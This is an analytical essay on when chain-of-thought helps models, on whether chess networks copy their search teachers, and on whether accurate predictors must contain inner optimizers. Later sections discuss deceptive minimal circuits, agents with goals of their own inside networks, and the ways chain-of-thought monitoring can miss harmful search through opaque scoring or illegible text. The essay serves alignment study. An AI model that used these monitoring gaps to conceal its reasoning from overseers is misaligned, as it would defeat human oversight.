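In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested three open models from 2024 on the same questions with and without room for written steps. GSM8K contains school word problems that take two to eight steps, MATH contains competition problems, MMLU covers knowledge of 57 subjects, and HumanEval asks for short computer programs. Each cell in the table gives accuracy without written steps, then accuracy with them.

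| Test | Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1%, 91.1% | 13.8%, 73.6% | 39.9%, 93.8% |
| MATH | 16.8%, 84.3% | 4.7%, 63.3% | 31.9%, 87.3% |
| MMLU | 74.1%, 78.7% | 68.8%, 71.3% | 82.0%, 84.4% |
| HumanEval | 74.4%, 45.7% | 51.8%, 61.0% | 62.2%, 85.4% |

Writing out steps made a very large difference in mathematics and very little in general knowledge. In programming, it helped the largest model and hurt the smallest. Within a benchmark, when models answered without writing out steps, accuracy fell as the questions needed more steps. When they wrote the steps out, accuracy stayed roughly level.

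Kurtulush interprets this pattern as a limit on serial depth and classes GSM8K and MATH as P-complete. That label doesn't fit GSM8K, whose word problems take at most eight simple steps and can be handled by a shallow circuit. The 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers, or eight for each step of the longest GSM8K problems, yet without written steps it gets 60% of the answers wrong. It probably hasn't learned to use its layers to carry out the steps.

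The unconditional limit that Chen, Peng and Wu proved for multi-layer decoders doesn't explain the failures either. Kurtulush calculates that, for the smallest of the three models, it would apply only to prompts of about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens.

The test also doesn't strictly limit models to one pass, because each additional token they write takes another. They could write up to 32 tokens on GSM8K and MMLU, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval, where the answer is a program. These limits leave little room for reasoning.

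Training a model to skip the steps is closer to chess, where the network learns from the results of searches and then plays without searching. Kurtulush cites an early attempt from 2021, in which Cobbe and coauthors trained a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K math problems. The model solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write out the solution, but only 5.2% when trained to give just the final answer.

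Training on the right answers therefore wasn't enough to teach that model how to calculate them. Chess networks had far more examples to learn from, and models have improved greatly since 2021 and 2024, so these results don't reliably show what current language models can do in a single pass.

### Do students copy their teachers' mistakes?

Ratings and puzzle scores measure how well a student plays, but not whether it fails on the same problems as its teacher. The two measures can also rank networks differently. Monroe and colleagues' network is rated 75 points higher than Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer when it chooses a move in a single pass, but it solves slightly fewer puzzles, 93.5% compared with 94.2% in the same test.

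Puzzle scores give a minimum for how many of the student's mistakes are its own. Of the 10,000 puzzles, the largest Stockfish student failed about 460 and Stockfish itself failed about 20. Even if the student failed every puzzle that Stockfish failed, about 440 of its failures, or at least 95%, were not copied from Stockfish. The scores don't show whether the student reproduced any of Stockfish's failures.

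The rate at which a student picks the teacher's move is a better measure, but it depends on how consistent the teacher is. A small Stockfish student chose the engine's top move in 63% of test positions, and a 4-million-parameter Leela student chose the search's top move in 58.5%. Monroe and colleagues point out that no student could come close to 100%, because Leela's self-play involves chance and many positions have several good moves. Running the same search repeatedly would show how much of the disagreement is avoidable.

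Leela's training target is a probability distribution that records how one search divided its simulations. Comparing a student's predictions with this target does not test how well the student imitates the search's output distribution. A search that puts 70% of its simulations into one move will normally play that move every time in a tournament, so its output distribution gives the move a probability close to 1. A student that predicts 70% therefore matches the target but not the output distribution.

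Ruoss and colleagues published their data and trained networks, so researchers could test whether a student copies its teacher's mistakes. They would first use a much longer Stockfish search to find positions where the 50-millisecond teacher chose a bad move, then count how often the student chooses the same move. This count alone would be hard to interpret, because some bad moves are tempting for any player. A second student, trained on the longer search but otherwise identical, would provide a baseline. If the first student made the fast teacher's mistakes more often than the second did, it would have learned something about how the fast search fails.

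The same data could show whether a student plays like its teacher does when given less time. Researchers could compare the student's moves with Stockfish's at several shorter time limits, including one at which the two have the same rating. If both made the same mistakes, the student's single pass would be a fair substitute for a shorter search. If the student made its mistakes in other positions, as the discarded sacrifices suggest Leela does, researchers could infer little from equal strength about how closely it imitates any search.

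## Does accurate prediction of a searcher require a searcher inside?

Chess networks learn a great deal from the results of searches without running those searches themselves. Some alignment researchers still argue that a network can't predict people well unless something inside it searches as people do. If they are right, a developer who only wanted a text predictor could end up with a system that pursues goals.

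*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. The definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, so two networks can have identical outputs even if only one is an optimizer.

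### From prediction to optimization

No single author sets out the whole argument, but its parts fit together as follows:

1. Training rewards a network for every improvement in its predictions, even beyond human ability.
2. Much of the training text records the results of searches, because people plan, calculate and revise before they write.
3. Predicting those results accurately takes about as much serial computation as the searches did. (This is the premise that computational lower bounds could support.)
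4. A network that does this much computation does it by searching, or by simulating someone who searches.
5. Training can find such a network.
6. Further training can turn the search machinery to goals of the network's own.

Yudkowsky argues for something close to the first three premises in *GPTs are predictors not imitators*. Someone who makes up nonsense words can choose any word, but a predictor has to work out which one comes next. People also spend hours or days on texts that GPT-4 must predict in "200 serial steps or however many layers it's got". Because predicting is a different and harder task than writing, Yudkowsky thinks it would be surprising if the network thought the way people do, and he doesn't conclude that it contains a copy of the writer.

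An influential account from 2022 instead treats the network as a simulator. It compares the network to the laws of physics, and the characters in a text to objects that obey those laws. When the network continues a story about two characters with opposite goals, it pursues neither goal itself.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) doubt that a network could simulate one writer at a time, because what people write depends on the world around them. They expect a capable network to predict text from a model of the world. They also rule out a loose collection of heuristics once models reach human level, because predicting people "should require some degree of optimization", and they give no other argument for the fourth premise.

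Both papers cautiously support the sixth premise. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that a system that can reason about optimizers can probably reuse that machinery to optimize. The 2023 paper describes how this might happen if a network starts out predicting a helpful person and reinforcement learning then removes everything except that person's ability to pursue a goal. The paper still concludes that predictors are easier to keep safe than other powerful systems, because prediction is a simple goal for a network to learn.

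### Depth without search, and search without depth

The third premise holds for some searches if the standard conjectures are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention one that resembles human planning, the search for the best plan in a Markov decision process, which is a model of a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that this problem is P-complete. The premise isn't true in general, because other searches have shortcuts and some tasks that look serial have fast parallel algorithms.

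The fourth premise doesn't follow, even where it is true. Because a lower bound applies to every possible method, it gives no evidence about which method a network uses, though it is good evidence of how much depth the network needs.

Predicting the school secretary's list of exams is P-complete, so it probably requires a long chain of dependent steps. But each step only checks whether the next exam clashes with one already on the list. The calculation doesn't compare alternatives or score anything, so a network could carry it out in full without being an optimizer.

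A very shallow circuit can still fit the 2019 definition of an optimizer. In the small game with four moves, a circuit of depth three can compare every reply and return the move with the best guaranteed score. It fits the definition because it evaluates several options and picks one by an explicit objective.

A network with enough depth may also reach the right answer by a route no person would take. Someone who follows the cups through 1,000 shuffles sees 1,000 arrangements. A network that combines neighboring shuffles in pairs always gets the same answer, but it computes only 11 of those arrangements: the ones after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 shuffles, and the final one.

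### Searches that are too long for the network

A lower bound can even be evidence against a searcher inside the network. Suppose every way of reliably predicting a writer's conclusion takes at least 10,000 dependent steps, and one forward pass can perform only 100. Then the pass can't contain the writer's search or anything equivalent to it, and the network has to rely on heuristics and calibrated uncertainty.

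The third premise therefore supports the fourth only for searches that are too hard for a shortcut but short enough for the network to complete. Yudkowsky's contrast between days of writing and 200 serial steps shows how demanding the training task is, not that GPT-4 succeeds at it.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post made a related objection. One distinguished predicting text well enough to function as a typical person from predicting it almost perfectly. Only the second is clearly harder than being human, and no network has to achieve it. Another noted that Yudkowsky, in the comments, defended only the weaker claim that human ability isn't enough to solve the prediction task completely. That claim is correct, but it is about the task, not the network trained on it. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* warns against confusing what training rewards with what happens inside the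 system. People usually direct this warning at those who dismiss language models as mere predictors, but it applies equally to anyone who infers an inner searcher from the difficulty of the task.

Hubinger and colleagues think a model will probably represent a writer's immediate surroundings in detail and distant events only roughly, because extra detail improves the predictions less and less. By the same reasoning, the model should represent long calculations in the writer's head only roughly.

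When a network's prediction is uncertain, its loss stays above the minimum, so training continues to favor anything that resolves the uncertainty. Where a few more steps of search would help and the network has layers available to compute them, training favors learning to search.

### Paying for depth with size

A network can also use size in place of depth. In the restricted cup game, a circuit can combine several shuffles in one round if it stores a table with a row for every possible sequence of that many shuffles. Larger tables let it combine more shuffles at once, so it needs fewer rounds.

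| Rounds | Shuffles combined at a time | Rows in each table |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3,600 |
| 5 | 4 | 13 million |
| 3 | 10 | $6 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 2 | 32 | $8 \times 10^{56}$ |
| 1 | 1,000 | about $10^{1778}$ |

Going from ten rounds to five is feasible, but going from five to three takes more rows than any existing network has parameters. With this method, extra size can therefore realistically make up for only a little missing depth.

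Stored knowledge could help more than these tables suggest, because a trained network doesn't have to store raw cases. Fortnow's *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) compares learned weights to non-uniform circuits. Each circuit in a non-uniform family can contain its own stored information, so one short program doesn't have to be able to generate them all, and the theory ignores the time needed to find that information. A single set of weights that handles texts of every length is uniform, but developers keep training larger networks with new weights, and the series of networks doesn't have to follow any simple rule.

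Fortnow used to regard non-uniformity as a technicality that rarely gave circuits much extra power, but changed that view because of the recent success of AI. Theorists can prove very little about how much power non-uniformity adds. In October 2025, Fortnow noted that nobody could prove that non-uniform TC0 circuits fail to solve even one problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. It would be astonishing if these circuits could solve every problem in NEXP.

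Some limits on imitating a search apply only when one set of weights must handle every problem size. The proof that no transformer of fixed depth plays perfect chess on boards of every size makes this assumption, so it doesn't apply to a developer who trains a new network for each size. The limit on the restricted cup game can also cover that case, because theorists can state the conjecture behind it for non-uniform circuits, which may differ for each input size.

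Non-uniformity also allows the search to happen during training instead of in the forward pass. Training a large network takes far more computation than running it once, and the lower bounds on a forward pass exclude the computation used in training. Training can try many strategies and leave only the successful ones in the weights. The network is then more like a bottle cap, which results from its designer's search but does no searching.

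### Why stored answers run out

In a footnote to his 2019 post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger argues that if a network has to solve enough different learning problems, a table of solutions eventually becomes longer than an algorithm that learns each solution when it is needed. This happens because each new problem lengthens the table but not the algorithm.

The chess transformer trained on 15.3 billion estimates from Stockfish, each of which takes seven bits to record. Its 270 million parameters, at 32 bits each, could hold only about 8% of these estimates, so the network must have found patterns that apply to many positions. It also plays well in positions that it never trained on.

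Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to argue that variety favors search. They measure effort in bits, where each bit halves the number of options still under consideration. Training has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ kinds of problem, each of which needs its own strategy. A network that applies $x$ bits of search to each problem as it arises costs $f(x)$ bits to build, and training divides the rest among the $N$ strategies. The total effort on each problem is

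$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

If the training budget allows it, the best $x$ satisfies $f'(x)=N$, meaning that one more bit of search would take $N$ bits to build. The best amount of search therefore increases with variety, as long as each extra bit of search takes more bits to build than the last.

For illustration, let $P$ be 10,000 and $f(x)$ be $x^2$. The last two columns assume that the network has enough computation for at most 20 bits of search.

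| Kinds of problem | Best amount of search | Total effort per problem | Best amount, limit of 20 | Total effort, limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 20 | 116 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 29.6 |

With ten kinds of problem, the networks rely almost entirely on stored strategies. With a thousand, the unlimited network relies entirely on search, while the limited network can't search enough and performs much worse. The 2019 paper mentions such a limit only in a footnote, but for a forward pass of fixed depth, the limit may be the most important part of the model.

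The model also assumes that no strategy is useful for more than one kind of problem, but real problems overlap. A chess network can learn once that an exposed king is dangerous and use this in millions of positions without comparing lines of play. The variety of problems is a good reason to expect general procedures, but search is only one kind of general procedure.

One reader of Hubinger's post asked why the fastest program would search for a good strategy when it could already contain one, and suggested that a combination of good heuristics would usually be faster. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. There are infinitely many such functions, and it is hard to imagine a faster method than moving downhill step by step. The reader agreed that a table of stored answers would fail there but still expected heuristics to be faster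 on most structured problems, and neither of them had a proof.

### What training finds

A search procedure often has a short description. The instructions for solving any maze take less space than a list of the turns in one very large maze, so a training method that favors short programs should favor search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues, however, that today's methods don't look for the shortest program. They work with a fixed amount of computation, and search uses computation that the network could spend on a better direct strategy.

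Hubinger and colleagues had already suggested that a preference for short programs makes optimizers more likely and a penalty on running time makes them less likely. They also conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit for a problem is never an optimizer. In *Open question*, Paul Christiano had asked more narrowly whether the smallest circuit that predicts well could contain a "daemon", an agent that predicts well only while doing so serves its own goals.

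Hubinger's post gives a proof that if the fastest way to solve some collection of tasks is to learn a strategy for each one, and the learned strategy for one of them is deceptive, then there is a single combined task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. But a reader pointed out that the proof works for any property substituted for deception and never uses the assumption that the circuit learns. The proof shows that two open questions are equivalent but doesn't answer either.

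Training may also fail to find a search procedure that the network could run, just as it missed the shortcut in the four-cup game. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a partial search algorithm may not improve the network's predictions.

Still, parts of a search can be useful by themselves. A chess network that checks one reply to one move plays better than a network that checks none, so training can build up look-ahead gradually. The 2019 paper predicted that a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn "something like a tree search" to play chess well. The look-ahead inside Leela networks partly supports this prediction, although nobody has found a network that repeats the long sequence of simulations it learned from.

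Whether this counts as search depends on how search is defined. The chess networks fall somewhere between a thermostat, which responds directly to its input, and a program that lists every possible plan and scores each one, which clearly searches.

The final premise needs separate support. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue against a version of it that they attribute to Yudkowsky. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. If a network uses the routine to predict how a person would order computers by email, it predicts the emails but doesn't send them. Cohen and Hutter add that people plan rather lazily, so predicting them doesn't require a planner that would seize every available resource.

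They also argue that an agent inside the network would gain nothing by merely approving good predictions that another part had made. A constant could do the same job, and training would tend to replace the agent with one. This argument is strong for pure imitation but less convincing for current models, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning to get results. The 2023 paper expects the risk that training will repurpose planning machinery to be greatest during reinforcement learning. Lower bounds on serial depth don't help decide this, because the same circuit can predict a plan or carry it out, depending on how its output is used.

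### Reading the search in the text

Lower bounds cover every method, which is an advantage for oversight. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' case for monitoring chains of thought therefore holds whether the model is searching, simulating a person or using a less familiar method. Someone who reads the intermediate results doesn't have to know in advance which algorithm to look for.

Monitoring of this kind works only if the model's opaque serial depth stays low and the search is long enough to need the text.

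The text must also be legible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give two reasons to expect this of current models: developers trained them directly on human writing, and other training has so far changed their use of language much less. The second reason weakens if training for correct answers grows. Researchers can test legibility by checking whether someone who reads only the chain of thought can tell that the prompt was different, which steps led to the answer, or what the answer will be like.

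Hubinger and colleagues worry that a predictor might search internally over algorithms and run one with harmful goals. They propose relying on written reasoning and keeping each pass through the model too weak for such a search. They add that this will last only if a model reasoning over many passes becomes able to oversee that kind of search before a single pass becomes able to perform it.

A model that reasons in writing has to divide a problem into parts, and the division that suits a person may not suit the model. If it doesn't, developers competing for the best results have a reason to let the written reasoning become less human, which could make it harder to read.

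Some harmful behavior may not require a long search. A model might find a bad plan in a few steps, or training might have already found the plan and stored it in the weights. In either case, the lower bounds give no reason to expect a written trace.

A trace can also leave out the most important part of a search, which is how the model scores its options. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that each readable state is a snapshot of the computation and doesn't explain the algorithm. A model might write down every option and its score but compute each score inside a single pass. A reader could then follow the whole search without knowing what the model was trying to achieve.
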